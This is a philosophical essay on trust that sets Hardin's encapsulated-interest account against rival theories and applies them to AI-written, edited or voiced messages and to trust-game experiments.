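In *Internet Capital*, Hardin claims that most rival theories of trust are really theories of trustworthiness. If trusting people just means believing that they are trustworthy, there is little to add about trust itself, and the interesting question is why people do what they are trusted to do. On this view, Baier's proposal that trust is reliance on goodwill describes one of the motives that make people trustworthy. Hardin accepts that some people are trustworthy because they are morally committed to keeping agreements, or because they want to be people others can rely on, but he thinks encapsulated interest is a far more common motive than either.

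One of Hardin's arguments for putting relationships first concerns disagreements about the same person. Suppose Martin trusts Ruth and another colleague, Owen, distrusts her. If Ruth's trustworthiness depended on her character or principles, one of them would have to be wrong. But if it depends on her relationships, both may be right, because she may want to stay on good terms with Martin and not care what happens to Owen.

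The charge that others have confused trust with trustworthiness fits Baier better than Holton, who defines trust by what the truster is ready to feel and needs no theory of what motivates the person trusted. Pope also questions whether believing someone trustworthy is enough for trust. He imagines a patient who judges a doctor to be honest, competent and reliable in general but still doesn't trust her, because the stakes are very high or because she seems to despise him. Hardin can answer both versions. A doctor who despises the patient has less reason to take his interests to heart, so the patient lacks the specific belief that Hardin's account requires. A patient facing a dangerous operation may trust the doctor as much as ever but need to be surer than usual before acting on that trust.

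### A loan with numbers

In his 1990 account of trust, the sociologist James Coleman treated the decision to trust as a bet. According to Pope, Coleman thought a person deciding whether to trust has to weigh only how much she could lose, how much she could gain and how likely the other person is to prove trustworthy. She gains on average if the possible gain multiplied by the chance of success is larger than the possible loss multiplied by the chance of failure.

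Here is an illustration with invented figures. Anna can lend Ben 100. She will get back 120 if he repays and nothing if he doesn't, so she stands to gain 20 or lose 100. If p is the chance that Ben repays, the loan is worth making when

20p > 100(1 − p)

which means that p must be greater than 100/120, or about 0.83. If the chance of repayment is 0.9, Anna gains 8 on average. If it is 0.8, she loses 4. Although Ben is then four times as likely to repay as not, she should keep her money.

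Coleman's rule sets how high Anna's expectation has to be, but she still has to form one. On Hardin's account, she does this by looking at the deal from Ben's side. Suppose Ben earns 10 from each round of honest borrowing. Anna will keep lending as long as he repays, but if he keeps the money, he gains 100 once and she never lends to him again. Let d be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Honest dealing is then worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, which equals 10/(1 − d). This matches or exceeds the 100 he would gain by keeping the loan only if d is 0.9 or more. If d is 0.8, honesty brings Ben 50 on average, so he does better by keeping the loan, but if d is 0.95, honesty brings him 200.

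So Anna should ask how likely Ben thinks it is that they will do business again. The answer doesn't give her p directly, because Ben could have every reason to repay and still lose the money, or be too short-sighted to care about next year's loans.

The same calculation shows why trust has limits even between people who know each other well. If the loan were 1,000 and an honest round still earned Ben only 10, d would have to be at least 0.99. People need the law for deals that large, and Hardin gives the example of selling a house. Few people would sell theirs to a buyer who promised large monthly payments for twenty years under a contract that no court would enforce.

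The example simplifies Hardin's account by assuming that Ben cares only about money. If he also likes Anna, he would lose more than his future earnings from her by keeping the loan, and he might repay at a much lower d. Hardin also uses "trust" differently from Coleman, to mean the expectation behind the bet rather than the bet itself. Pope repeats an example of Simpson's about a nephew whose rich aunt has pledged to help him if he ever falls on hard times. He never does, so he never has to rely on her, but it is natural to say that he trusted her all along. This supports Hardin, since the nephew had the expectation but never placed the bet. Similarly, Anna might trust Ben a good deal and still decide that the loan is not worth the risk.

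### What the internet can and cannot secure

In 2004 Hardin applied his account to dealings on the internet and concluded that the internet is far better than older tools for things people can check, but often much worse for securing commitments. He describes finding in minutes a fact that would once have taken days in a library. Sometimes he finds it on a hobbyist's website, then checks it in a newspaper or encyclopedia. He can then believe the hobbyist's claim without trusting the hobbyist.

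A promise can't be checked when it is made, so the person relying on it needs to know what would make the other person keep it. Offline, it is often a many-sided relationship that both people want to preserve. Online relationships typically involve just one narrow activity. The people may not know each other's names, they have no dealings elsewhere, and either can disappear at any moment. In the loan example, d is low. If the chance of another round is only a half, honest dealing is worth 20 to Ben and keeping the money is worth 100.

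Hardin goes through the devices that make people reliable offline and asks which would work online. Members of a small community can enforce its norms because they all see what the others do, but he doubts that such norms can work between internet users who have no other ties. A shop's reputation does work online. Hardin thinks it matters to customers because of the shop's interest in its future, though people usually think of a reputation as a record of past conduct. His example is John Wanamaker, who drew customers to his Philadelphia department store by promising full refunds with no questions asked, when almost every other seller left buyers to look out for themselves. Hardin sees Amazon the same way. He says he doesn't trust either and only needs them to be competent, which includes understanding that they need customers to come back.

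Third-party certification is another way to secure good behaviour from people one would not otherwise trust. A neighbour might recommend a plumber, or a professional body might test a practitioner's competence. Sometimes a third party more or less guarantees that a stranger will do the job. The customer then has to judge the certifier instead of the stranger, which may be much easier when the certifier is a neighbour who will still live next door if the work turns out badly.

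Some online activities don't require trust. Hardin describes games with over a million players, most of them strangers, who don't need to rely on one another's fairness because the program limits what anyone can do. Trust may grow in self-help groups, whose members discuss personal problems under assumed names, because they risk exposure and people learn whether others are trustworthy by repeatedly taking risks with them. But some members of such groups have turned out to be impostors. People who start a romance by email can show good faith by revealing who they are. Hardin passes on the advice to meet soon, before they become attached to someone they wouldn't have liked in person.

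Hardin thinks trust matters online mainly in ordinary email, where most correspondents already know each other offline. Email can strengthen or damage these relationships. Messages are short and lack tone of voice and facial expression, and people who don't know what their colleagues think tend to assume the worst. So a curt email may make its reader distrust a sender who has done nothing wrong.

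Hardin doubted that the internet was very useful for the problems that people solve offline through long relationships, local norms and third-party enforcers, though he called the question open. He was too quick to say that only a stable institution like Amazon could have enough dealings online to earn a reputation. Individual sellers on eBay already had public feedback scores, which gave them something to lose. He could answer that the scores make sellers reliable but not trusted, which is how he thought of shops. That answer is consistent, but it means that much successful cooperation between strangers does not depend on trust in his sense.

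### Is it only knowledge and power?

Critics have asked whether Hardin's account, which explains trust by expectations and incentives, describes trust at all. The best-known version of this objection is in Becker's *Trust as Noncognitive Security about Motives* (1996). As Simpson sets it out, Becker takes trust to involve a readiness to believe what others say and to rely on them, and a sense of security about their motives. But someone who wants good results should believe and rely on people only as far as the evidence supports it. Anyone who does this consistently no longer needs these dispositions and is simply using knowledge of other people and power over them. Becker says that cognitive theories, on which trust is a judgement about what is true, "appear to eliminate what they say they describe".

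The economist Oliver Williamson drew a similar conclusion and was content with it. He assumed that people calculate outside intimate relationships, and that calculation leaves no room for trust, so he reserved the word for very special relations between family, friends and lovers. Simpson thinks this is too narrow, since it excludes much of what people ordinarily call trust.

Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, replies to Becker on Hardin's behalf that people often know someone's interests, or have power over them, without trusting them. Farrell takes from Hardin the example of a gunman who holds a gun to another person's head. The gunman knows that the victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, but is so certain of it that the question of trust doesn't arise. Hardin can add that the victim obeys because of the gun, not because he values any relationship with the gunman.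 *Probing the links between trustworthiness, trust, and emotion* makes the same distinction about contracts and courts, which align people's interests from outside the relationship, whereas encapsulated interest comes from within it.

Farrell shows that not all knowledge of other people's interests amounts to trust, but not that trust is anything more than knowledge. Hardin did not claim that it was, and Pope quotes him as writing that trust "is little more than knowledge". So Hardin accepts much of Becker's description but denies that it is an objection.

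Simpson imagines a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to the station, thanks her for her answer, and then asks the next person the same question. The first passer-by would be insulted. Simpson thinks this is because trusting people expresses respect for them, and that this is part of the value of trust. Hardin could explain the insult without adding to his account, since the second question shows that the traveller thinks she is lying or doesn't know the way. But she may also feel that the traveller ought to have trusted her. That is harder for Hardin to explain, because he treats trust as a belief, and nobody owes a stranger a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

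### Goodwill and optimism

Karen Jones argued in 1996 that trust is an affective attitude, closer to a feeling than to a calculation. In Simpson's summary of her account, people who trust are optimistic about the other person's competence and goodwill, and expect that person to be moved by the fact that someone is depending on them. Jones thought her view had the advantage of counting a wide range of trust as justified, whereas if trust were a belief, justifying it would often require more evidence than people have.

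She is right that people seldom work out their friends' incentives, and some people who trust couldn't do so at all. Simpson's example is a two-year-old who looks forward to the breakfast her father will give her but lacks the concepts she would need to hold him responsible in Holton's way. The example is just as much a problem for Hardin, because the child can hardly have a view about her father's reasons for valuing their relationship.

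Trust doesn't always involve goodwill, though. Simpson cites Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor's professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds them irritating. He adds an example of oligarchs who conspire to raise their prices one after another. The first to move has to trust the rest to follow, since they could hold their prices down and take her customers. None of them likes the others, but she goes ahead because she has good reason to think they will do their part. Hardin's account fits this case well if her reason is that they all want the arrangement to last. It can also include goodwill as one of the things that make a person likely to do what they are trusted to do.

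Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, develops a suggestion of Hardin's into an argument against demanding definitions of trust like Jones's. Trust is of interest partly because it is supposed to explain how people start to cooperate. Nickel describes the French explorer La Salle arriving by canoe at an Illinois settlement, with his men holding their guns. Some of the Illinois aimed arrows at them. Then two chiefs came forward with a calumet, a ceremonial pipe used as a sign of peace, and La Salle displayed one too. Soon the French were sitting in the camp while their hosts fed them by hand.

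If trust requires optimism about goodwill, either these people did not trust each other, and trust doesn't explain how their cooperation began, or they were optimistic with hardly any grounds. Nickel therefore prefers a broad concept, closer to Coleman's, that covers many reasons for relying on people. This is a strong argument if the purpose of a theory of trust is to explain cooperation, but Jones was also trying to describe what trust is like for the person who has it. The argument also causes some trouble for Hardin, since the French and the Illinois had no relationship to preserve, only the prospect of one. Nickel notes that participants in experiments often entrust money to strangers they will never deal with again, which Hardin's account does not easily explain.

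### Trusting below the threshold

Holton's shopkeeper poses a different problem for Hardin, because she knows how weak her evidence is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she could lose 100 from the till and would gain 20 from having a reliable assistant. Under Coleman's rule, she should hand her employee the till only if she thinks the chance that he will be honest is above 0.83. She puts the chance at 0.6 but hands him the till anyway.

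This doesn't have to be irrational. If the shopkeeper values her employee's return to an honest life at 80, she stands to gain 100 rather than 20, and the threshold falls to 0.5. Coleman can therefore explain her action as a sensible bet. Hardin can accept the arithmetic and point out that her expectation was 0.6 before she thought about reforming the man and is still 0.6 afterwards. On his view, she is prepared to take a greater risk but doesn't trust the man any more than she did.

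Pope thinks that refusing to call such cases trust risks begging the question, because what makes a person worthy of trust depends on what trust is. Simpson counts the shopkeeper as a counterexample to simple belief accounts, and adds Bishop Myriel from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Myriel gives a bed for the night to Jean Valjean, a released convict, who runs off with his silver. When the police bring Valjean back, Myriel says there was no theft and gives him the candlesticks too. He then tells Valjean not to forget his promise to become an honest man, although Valjean has made no such promise. Simpson grants that this is above all an act of mercy, but thinks that Myriel also trusts him. Hardin could call it mercy and hope rather than trust. The shopkeeper is the more convincing example, since calling Myriel's act mercy seems to leave less for trust to explain.

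### Several forms of trust

Simpson doubts that anyone can settle such disputes by arguing over cases, because he thinks "trust" means several things. A man who says he will trust his wife and not be jealous is talking about a feeling. Someone who lends a car and trusts the borrower to return it on time is talking about what the borrower owes them. Someone who vows to trust a friend come what may has made a decision, and someone who trusts a friend because they know the friend is honourable has a belief. Simpson suggests that these uses, unlike the unrelated meanings of "bank", all grew out of the idea of relying on other people's free cooperation. That would also explain why trust is out of place when someone is forced to cooperate at gunpoint.

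If Simpson is right, Hardin and Holton are partly arguing about a word. They can agree that the shopkeeper doubts her employee, relies on him to handle the till and is ready to feel betrayed if he steals. Holton calls this trust, while Hardin calls it taking a risk. Simpson thinks each describes something that people do call trust, and is wrong only if he claims that nothing else counts as trust. A weakness of Simpson's theory is that a list of forms doesn't explain what they are all for. Pope, who also thinks that trust takes many forms, proposes that their shared function is to dispose people to rely on one another.

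The rest of the disagreement is about reasons for trusting, and choosing a definition won't remove it. Simpson distinguishes trust that follows the evidence from trust that goes beyond it for the sake of a relationship, and the two can conflict. In Baker's example, the accused woman's friends risk being wrong if they believe her and failing her if they don't. Simpson argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, so he agrees with Hardin about how people should usually decide whom to trust, but he rejects the claim that trust is always a belief.

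## What the two accounts imply when AI writes, edits or voices the message

Holton in 1994 and Hardin in 2004 were not writing about software that composes messages, and how their accounts apply to it depends largely on what the sender still does. Whether software wrote, edited or voiced a message from Ruth, Martin can ask whether he has as much reason to believe the claim as before, whether Ruth still vouches for it, and whom he would resent if it proved false.

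### A corrected email

Suppose Ruth types that the "quartely" report is "reddy", and a spelling checker corrects both words. Martin has as much reason to believe her as he would if she had typed them correctly. She chose the claim and knows whether it is true, and if she made it up, he would resent her. On Holton's account, nothing has changed. On Hardin's account, she has the same reasons to deal honestly with Martin, but he has lost a small piece of evidence about her, because an error-free email no longer shows that she took care over it.

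Corrections can also alter a claim. Suppose Ruth means to write that the report is not ready, types "nor ready", and the software changes this to "now ready". Martin then promises the report to his client. Ruth was sincere and knew the facts, but she sent a false claim she never meant to make. When Martin finds out, he has no reason to think she lied, though he might fairly be annoyed that she didn't reread the message. If Faulkner is right that trusting someone for the truth includes relying on them to take care, Ruth has let Martin down a little.

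### An apology sent unread

Now suppose the report went out with a blank chapter and Martin lost the client. Ruth types "apologise to Martin about the report" into an assistant and sends the result without reading it. According to the email, she is deeply sorry, has since gone through every chapter herself, and will make sure it never happens again.

In fact she hasn't opened the report. The assistant had no way of knowing whether she had, so Martin's only reason to believe that sentence is that it appears above Ruth's name. He has slightly better reason to believe she is sorry, because she did ask the assistant for an apology, though she may only have wanted to end an awkward silence. Ruth doesn't know she has made the promise, so it can't affect what she does.

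In one sense Ruth vouches for all of this. She sent it as her own, and on Moran's account people who openly tell someone something take responsibility for its truth, just as a person who signs a contract without reading it still has to keep to it. But Ruth has taken responsibility for statements she is in no position to back up. If Martin discovers that nobody checked the chapters, he will resent her and not the assistant, probably more so if she tells him the software made it up.

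On Holton's account, Martin trusts Ruth to speak knowledgeably and sincerely. People are often sincere in words they didn't choose, as when a manager signs a letter that a secretary drafted or a mourner sends a printed card. Ruth would have spoken sincerely if she had read the draft and sent it because it expressed what she thought. Because she never saw the sentence, she cannot be sincere about it. She isn't exactly lying either, but she has let Martin think that she considered what to say to him.

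Martin can still trust her, because trust is an attitude of his and he doesn't know how she produced the email. But she isn't doing what he trusts her to do. If he knew, he could trust her only for asking the AI for an apology. He would have to treat the rest of the email as an indicator, and a poor one.

An apology is also supposed to do more than inform. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because they lack the moral agency that a real one requires. The paper says an apology can defuse resentment and make forgiveness possible, but only if each side recognises the other as a moral agent who can change their behaviour on purpose. It quotes Hieronymi's remark that the injured person, by accepting, "in some way ratifies, or makes real, the offender's change of heart". Ruth, unlike a chatbot, has moral agency, so she can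 apologise. But if she only wanted to be done with the matter, there was no change of heart for Martin to ratify, and he would be forgiving her by mistake.

An apology that Ruth wrote with the assistant is a harder case. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza has argued that co-writing an apology to a partner with a language model can be good for the relationship. Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, agrees that it may help, but thinks it cannot fully meet a standard he calls second-person authenticity, which applies when a relationship calls for someone to do a thing personally. His objection is plausible for couples but less so for colleagues, since Martin may want only a complete report and an apology that Ruth means.

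Some messages have little purpose apart from showing that the sender cares. Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, discusses a letter that Vanderbilt University sent to its students after a shooting at Michigan State University. The letter, which ChatGPT had written, expressed the administration's wish that the community would "reflect on the impact of such an event". A student could believe every sentence and still resent the university for sending a call to reflect that nobody there had composed.

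### Does AI change the sender's interest or only the evidence for it?

On Hardin's account, the unread apology does not change Ruth's reasons to honour Martin's trust. She still works with him and presumably still wants to, but he has less evidence of this. An apology that took her an uncomfortable half-hour would have shown that she valued the relationship enough to spend the time. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) argues that generative AI can make a written message seem much less credible and make it seem to have taken much less effort. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people learn less about a sender's moral character from messages labelled as AI-assisted.

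An example with invented figures shows how large the loss can be. Suppose Martin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Ruth cares about staying on good terms with him. Before AI, he would have expected 80 per cent of colleagues who cared to write an apology, and 20 per cent of those who didn't. An apology would then have raised his estimate to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. Now suppose AI makes apologies almost effortless to write, so that 90 per cent of those who care send one and so do 70 per cent of those who don't. An apology then raises his estimate only to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.28), or about 0.66, even though Ruth may care just as much as in the first case.

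Hardin described coming home from a trip abroad to more than 300 real emails. He never answered some of them and supposed he had probably offended people. An AI assistant could have answered them all, but then his correspondents could not have learnt from a reply whether they mattered to him.

AI could also affect the sender's interest in being honest, by giving him an excuse. In the earlier loan example, when the chance of another round was 0.95, honesty was worth 200 to Ben, of which 190 came from expected future dealings. Suppose he keeps Anna's 100 and tells her that an assistant wrote his promise to repay and that he thought the loan was a gift. If e is the chance that she accepts this and keeps lending, keeping the money is worth 100 + 190e, which is more than 200 when e is above about 0.53. Anna can remove the temptation by telling Ben beforehand that she will hold him to anything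 he sends, whoever or whatever wrote it.

A sender may also have a sound interest in a relationship and still treat the other person in a way they would object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Hardin with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He would count as trustworthy on Hardin's view because he takes their other interests into account, but the women would disagree if they knew why he employed them. Similarly, Ruth might value working with Martin so much that she has an assistant send him friendly notes for years. Hardin could answer that we always trust someone to do something in particular, and that Martin trusted Ruth about reports, not notes. That is a fair reply, but if Martin found out, he might well say he had trusted her to be the one writing to him.

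### An avatar on a call

Suppose next that Ruth joins a video call as an avatar that looks like her and moves its lips as she speaks. She tells Martin that the report is ready. The words are her own and she says them live, so he has as much reason to believe her as he would over the telephone. She vouches for the claim, and if it is false, he will resent her.

The participant stance involves reacting to how other people regard us, and people show much of this in their expressions, although Holton's definition of trust doesn't mention faces. If Ruth looks mortified when she talks about the blank chapter, Martin can see that she minds. If she appeared as an avatar with the same pleasant smile throughout, he couldn't see that, and he might begin to treat her more like software. He would then trust her less in Holton's sense, even though he had no new reason to doubt what she said about the report.

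On Hardin's account, the effect should depend on how well Martin knows her. If they have worked together for years, he has plenty of other evidence of her interest in honoring his trust, so an avatar should make little difference. If she is a stranger, her face may be most of the evidence he has, though it is doubtful that any face reveals much about a person's interests.

The avatar might also lead Martin to wonder whether he is talking to Ruth. If he suspects that someone else is speaking, he will doubt the claim because he no longer knows who is making it. He trusts Ruth as much as before, and would believe her at once if she rang him. An avatar that attends the call in her absence and answers questions from her files is closer to the unread apology, because Ruth doesn't know what it has told him.

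### Passing on an answer from a model

Reading a draft before sending it makes Ruth sincere but not knowledgeable. Suppose she asks a model to explain an accounting rule, believes the explanation and sends it to Martin as her own. He trusts her to know what she is talking about, but whether she does now depends on the model.

Models often guess when they can't answer a question correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum-effort setting, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly in its AA-Omniscience test. This doesn't mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are wrong. If it could answer 80 questions out of 100, it would guess on about 12 of the other 20 and decline the remaining 8, so about 13 per cent of the answers it gave would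 be wrong. To Ruth, a guess may look just like any other answer.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how people come to rely on AI to form, keep or revise their beliefs. They contrast this with ordinary testimony because the system generates or frames a claim the user would not have reached alone, rather than only passing on someone else's belief. So Martin could trace the explanation back to Ruth and find nobody behind her who knew the rule. Models do learn from texts by people who knew things, but *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that this history supports a model's output only where people's corrections on that matter have survived training.

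Is Ruth dishonest if she passes the explanation on? *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. A speaker should not assert something if she has reason to believe that the listener, given what he has at stake, would not rely on it if he knew her evidence. In the paper's example, a Greek general relies on an oracle's word when she tells her king that they will win a battle. She is honest if she believes that he would also plan a battle on an oracle's word, and less than fully honest if she knows that he has no faith in oracles.

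By this test, Ruth is honest if she thinks that Martin would happily use the model himself for a question of this importance. She is less than honest if she knows that he would want to check the rule before filing the company's accounts. In that case she can tell him where the explanation came from. But the test depends on what the speaker believes, so if Ruth and Martin shared a misplaced faith in the model, she could be honest with him while misinforming him. She would then fail Holton's requirement that she speak knowledgeably. Hardin's account has the same gap, since an interest in Martin's good opinion gives Ruth a reason to check the explanation but doesn't make her aware that it needs checking.

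### Trusting the system itself

In all these cases Ruth relies on software, and so does Martin, perhaps without realising it. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them could also trust it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, describes as standard the view that people can rely on AI but not trust it. On this view, trust between people depends on the other person's ability to act out of goodwill or honour a commitment, and AI systems lack the motives for either. If so, an assistant that invents a fact has malfunctioned, and feeling betrayed by it is a mistake, as it would be with an alarm clock.

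Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty has the same limit, so calling a system honest makes sense only if it is apt to treat the system as a person. They use this argument against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which he hopes to make safe by preventing it from being an agent and making it honest. They think he should talk about its reliability instead.

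People do seem to trust AI, which is a difficulty for this view. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Defenders can call this a widespread mistake. But Holton defines trust by the attitude of the person who trusts, and someone can rely on an assistant and be ready to feel betrayed by it even if it could never betray anyone. On his definition, trusting an AI system may be misguided but is possible. The view also depends on what AI systems lack, which could change, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues leave open whether one could ever be a person. On Hardin's account, the test would instead be whether the system values its relationship with the user, and an assistant that begins every conversation afresh has no relationship to value.

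Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can trust objects, not just rely on them. On his account, trusting something to do its job means not questioning that it will, which involves being disposed to accept that it will work and to brush aside doubts about accepting it. A novice climber who keeps telling herself that the rope will hold relies on it but doesn't trust it yet, whereas an experienced climber doesn't think about the rope at all. Nguyen thinks Holton's drama student is like the novice, since falling backwards into people's arms is an exercise for those still learning to trust.

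His most persuasive example is a car accident in which another driver hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as ever and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could not stop being suspicious of them. He had lost something other than his reliance on them or his belief in their goodwill.

Nguyen also explains why people talk of feeling betrayed by objects, or by the ground in an earthquake. They build some things so closely into how they think and act that when those things fail, it feels like a failing memory or a shaking hand. This is why a collapsing shelf only annoys him, but he reacts far more sharply when his computer mouse stops working. He calls this way of regarding things the integrative stance, by comparison with the participant stance.

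His account fits Ruth's attitude to her assistant well, since she sends its drafts without questioning them. Nguyen would call her technologically gullible if she had adopted that attitude too readily. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in a Google document, and he buys whatever is on it without asking who added it. This lets his spouse, and in principle Google, put things directly into his plans. Similarly, if Martin doesn't question Ruth's emails and she doesn't question her assistant, the assistant can put things directly into Martin's plans, though he never decided to allow it.

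The main difficulty is that this kind of betrayal doesn't give anyone a grievance. Nguyen describes the feeling as alienation, which is close to betrayal, and doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism. So he can explain why Ruth would be shaken to find that the assistant had invented a review of the chapters, but not whom Martin should blame. Those who want to reserve the word "trust" for people could accept nearly everything Nguyen says and call the attitude something else. He wouldn't mind much, since he cares more about the attitude than its name.

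A third view is that trust in a device is trust in the people behind it. Nguyen attributes this view to Sanford Goldberg, who thinks that when an iPhone fails, its owner feels betrayed by the company. This view has the advantage of giving people someone to hold to account. Nguyen replies that the makers of machine-learning systems no longer fully understand or control them, and that a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope is thinking about the rope's history, not the manufacturer's intentions. Neither reply is decisive for AI. A drug company that doesn't know exactly how its drug works is still answerable for testing it, and a model, unlike a rope, doesn't wear out with use.

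Another of Nguyen's observations is a stronger objection to Goldberg. If his laptop were faulty, he might be furious with Apple's manufacturing staff, but he wouldn't feel betrayed by them, because they aren't close to him. Martin is even further from the company that made Ruth's assistant. He isn't its customer, it has promised him nothing, and he may not know its name. Its interest in repeat business might make it reliable towards Ruth, but doesn't give it a relationship with Martin.

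Goldberg's view is stronger if it includes the people who use a system as well as those who make it. Ruth, whom Martin knows, used the assistant for her apology to him. He can trust her to use it carefully, which is roughly how the teachers in Punjab understood their own responsibility for AI-drafted work. That becomes harder when an assistant writes to him while she is asleep, because he could then trust her only to have chosen a good assistant and given it sensible limits.

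### What a recipient should lose

Researchers could test these accounts by asking recipients several questions about the same message. They could ask how likely the claim is to be true, how honest and competent the sender seems, and how likely the sender is to be loyal to them. They could also ask whether recipients would make plans based on the claim, and whether they would feel betrayed or merely disappointed if it were false. A single rating of trustworthiness won't distinguish Holton's account from Hardin's, since a fall in that rating is compatible with both. People's answers can also differ from their actions. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

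On Holton's account, recipients may lose their readiness to resent or thank the sender for the message. How much they lose should depend on whether the sender stood behind it, and very little on how many of the words came from software. An experimenter could show everyone the same email but vary what they are told about how much of it AI wrote and whether the sender read it before sending. If recipients cared a lot about AI's share even when they knew the sender had read and approved every word, Holton's account would be incomplete.

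On Hardin's account, recipients should be less confident that the sender will honour their trust. The drop should be largest between strangers, and larger for apologies and thanks, which people send partly to show that they care, than for plain facts. It should be smaller if recipients get the missing evidence another way, such as by learning that the sender will be working closely with them for the next two years. Holton would agree that learning this raises their confidence, but on his account it need not make them willing again to thank the sender for an apology she never read.

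On either account, a recipient can still believe the claim after losing trust in the speaker, if they have another reason to. Martin can open the folder, or learn that the assistant is nearly always right about which files are complete. Without such a reason, he should become less confident in the claim when he stops trusting Ruth to know and tell the truth.

The timing of disclosure should matter too. Suppose an email makes a claim that proves false, and nobody had read the email before it went out. Some recipients knew from the start that nobody had read it, and others learn this only afterwards. On Holton's account, those who knew were never in a position to trust the sender for the claim, so they should be mainly disappointed, while those who find out later should feel betrayed. On Hardin's account, those who knew should have expected less of the email and planned on it less, but his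 account gives no particular reason to think the two groups would feel differently about the sender.

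## Experiments between people without AI: money and lies

Economists and psychologists studied trust between strangers long before software could write people's messages. In some of their experiments, participants decide whether to risk money on another person, so researchers can compare what participants expect of that person with how they treat them. In others, participants judge whether someone is lying, usually with nothing at stake for themselves.

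### Five dollars and a stranger

The best-known money experiment is the trust game. A player receives some money and can keep it or hand it to a stranger. If she hands it over, the experimenters multiply it, and the stranger can return some of it or keep it all. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a version in which she starts with $5. If she hands it over, it becomes $20, and the stranger either gives her $10 or keeps everything. In the strictest versions, the players never learn each other's names or deal with each other again.

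People often hand over the $5, and strangers often return some of the $20. A stranger who cared only about money would keep it all, and a player who foresaw this would keep her $5. Hardin's account also gives her little reason to trust, since the stranger has no relationship with her to protect.

In 2009, Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether people hand money to a stranger because they expect to gain. They asked players how likely the stranger was to give money back, and what chance of winning they would need before staking $5 on a lottery that paid $10.

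| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance players gave that the stranger would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning they required from a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Players who handed over the money | 64% | 56% |
| Strangers who chose to return money | 79% | 90% |

If players had treated the stranger as a lottery, they would have handed over the money only when they thought his chance of returning it was at least as high as the chance of winning they required from a lottery. Only 30 per cent of players met that condition, but about twice as many handed over the money. In the first study, the average player even expected to lose money by doing so, because a 45 per cent chance of $10 is worth $4.50.

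Players also greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. One reason may be that a player who keeps her money never learns what the stranger would have done with it. When the researchers raised players' expectations in a later study, more of them handed over the money, and they profited. So expectations affect what people do, as Hardin would predict, but they don't explain why so many pessimists take the risk.

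Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a norm of respect. Keeping the $5 suggests that the stranger is a cheat, and people think it wrong to treat someone that way without cause. To test this, the researchers had some strangers toss a coin to decide whether to return the money, so their honesty no longer mattered. The coin gave players slightly better odds, but the share who handed over the money fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Players also thought it less rude to keep the $5 when a coin would decide, and this difference statistically accounted for the fall.

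Players' feelings fit this explanation. In studies that Dunning's group published in 2014, players who said that keeping the money would make them more tense, anxious or guilty were more likely to hand it over. This difference in feeling accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in what players did, compared with 9 per cent for the return they expected and 0.3 per cent for their tolerance of risk. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

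The way the researchers described the game also made a large difference. They gave 121 students in one study and 97 in another a trust game and a game with identical payoffs modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time. In the trust game, 63 per cent of students took the risk in the first study and 56 per cent in the second. In the other game, 31 and 36 per cent did. Students were slightly more pessimistic about their partners in the second game, but not by enough to explain the gap. When the researchers told them afterwards that the games were equivalent, many looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires. Other respondents compared the trust game to helping a colleague or giving someone a birthday present, and the prisoner's dilemma to poker or roulette.

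### Kindness, pressure or inattention

Kindness, in the sense of preferring $20 for a stranger to $5 for oneself, does not seem to explain why players hand over the money. Dunning and colleagues compared the trust game with a coin toss and found that people were no more willing to bet when winning also earned money for someone else. Players were also just as willing to hand over their $5 when the stranger already had $5 of his own. A study of Austrian children found a similar pattern. About 70 per cent of ten-year-olds handed over a bag of toys that the other child could share with them, compared with 27 per cent of kindergarteners. When they could only give the toys away, 27 per cent of the older children and 17 per cent of the younger ones did so.

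Social pressure is harder to rule out. Players handed over money just as often when nobody could find out what they had done, so they were not simply trying to impress the experimenters. But a norm that makes people feel guilty in private is still a kind of social pressure. Dunning and colleagues accept this and describe trust in the game as an obligation rather than a preference. Of the players who handed over the money, 41 per cent said they didn't want to or had mixed feelings about it, while 18 per cent had such doubts about whether they should.

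Another possibility is that players pay too little attention to what the stranger is likely to do. Evans and Krueger found in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust* that players' expectations influenced them more when the experimenters brought those expectations to mind or gave them precise odds. In *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, players often decided without looking up how much the stranger stood to gain by cheating. They understood that a greater temptation made him less likely to return the money, but they underestimated this effect and gave it too little weight in their decisions.

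That is awkward for Hardin, because Anna had to work out a stranger's temptation before lending to Ben. Hardin could reply that he is describing how people judge those they know, and that a lazy judgement is still a judgement. He would say that the pessimists take a risk out of politeness but don't trust. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the politeness exists or why it works so well.

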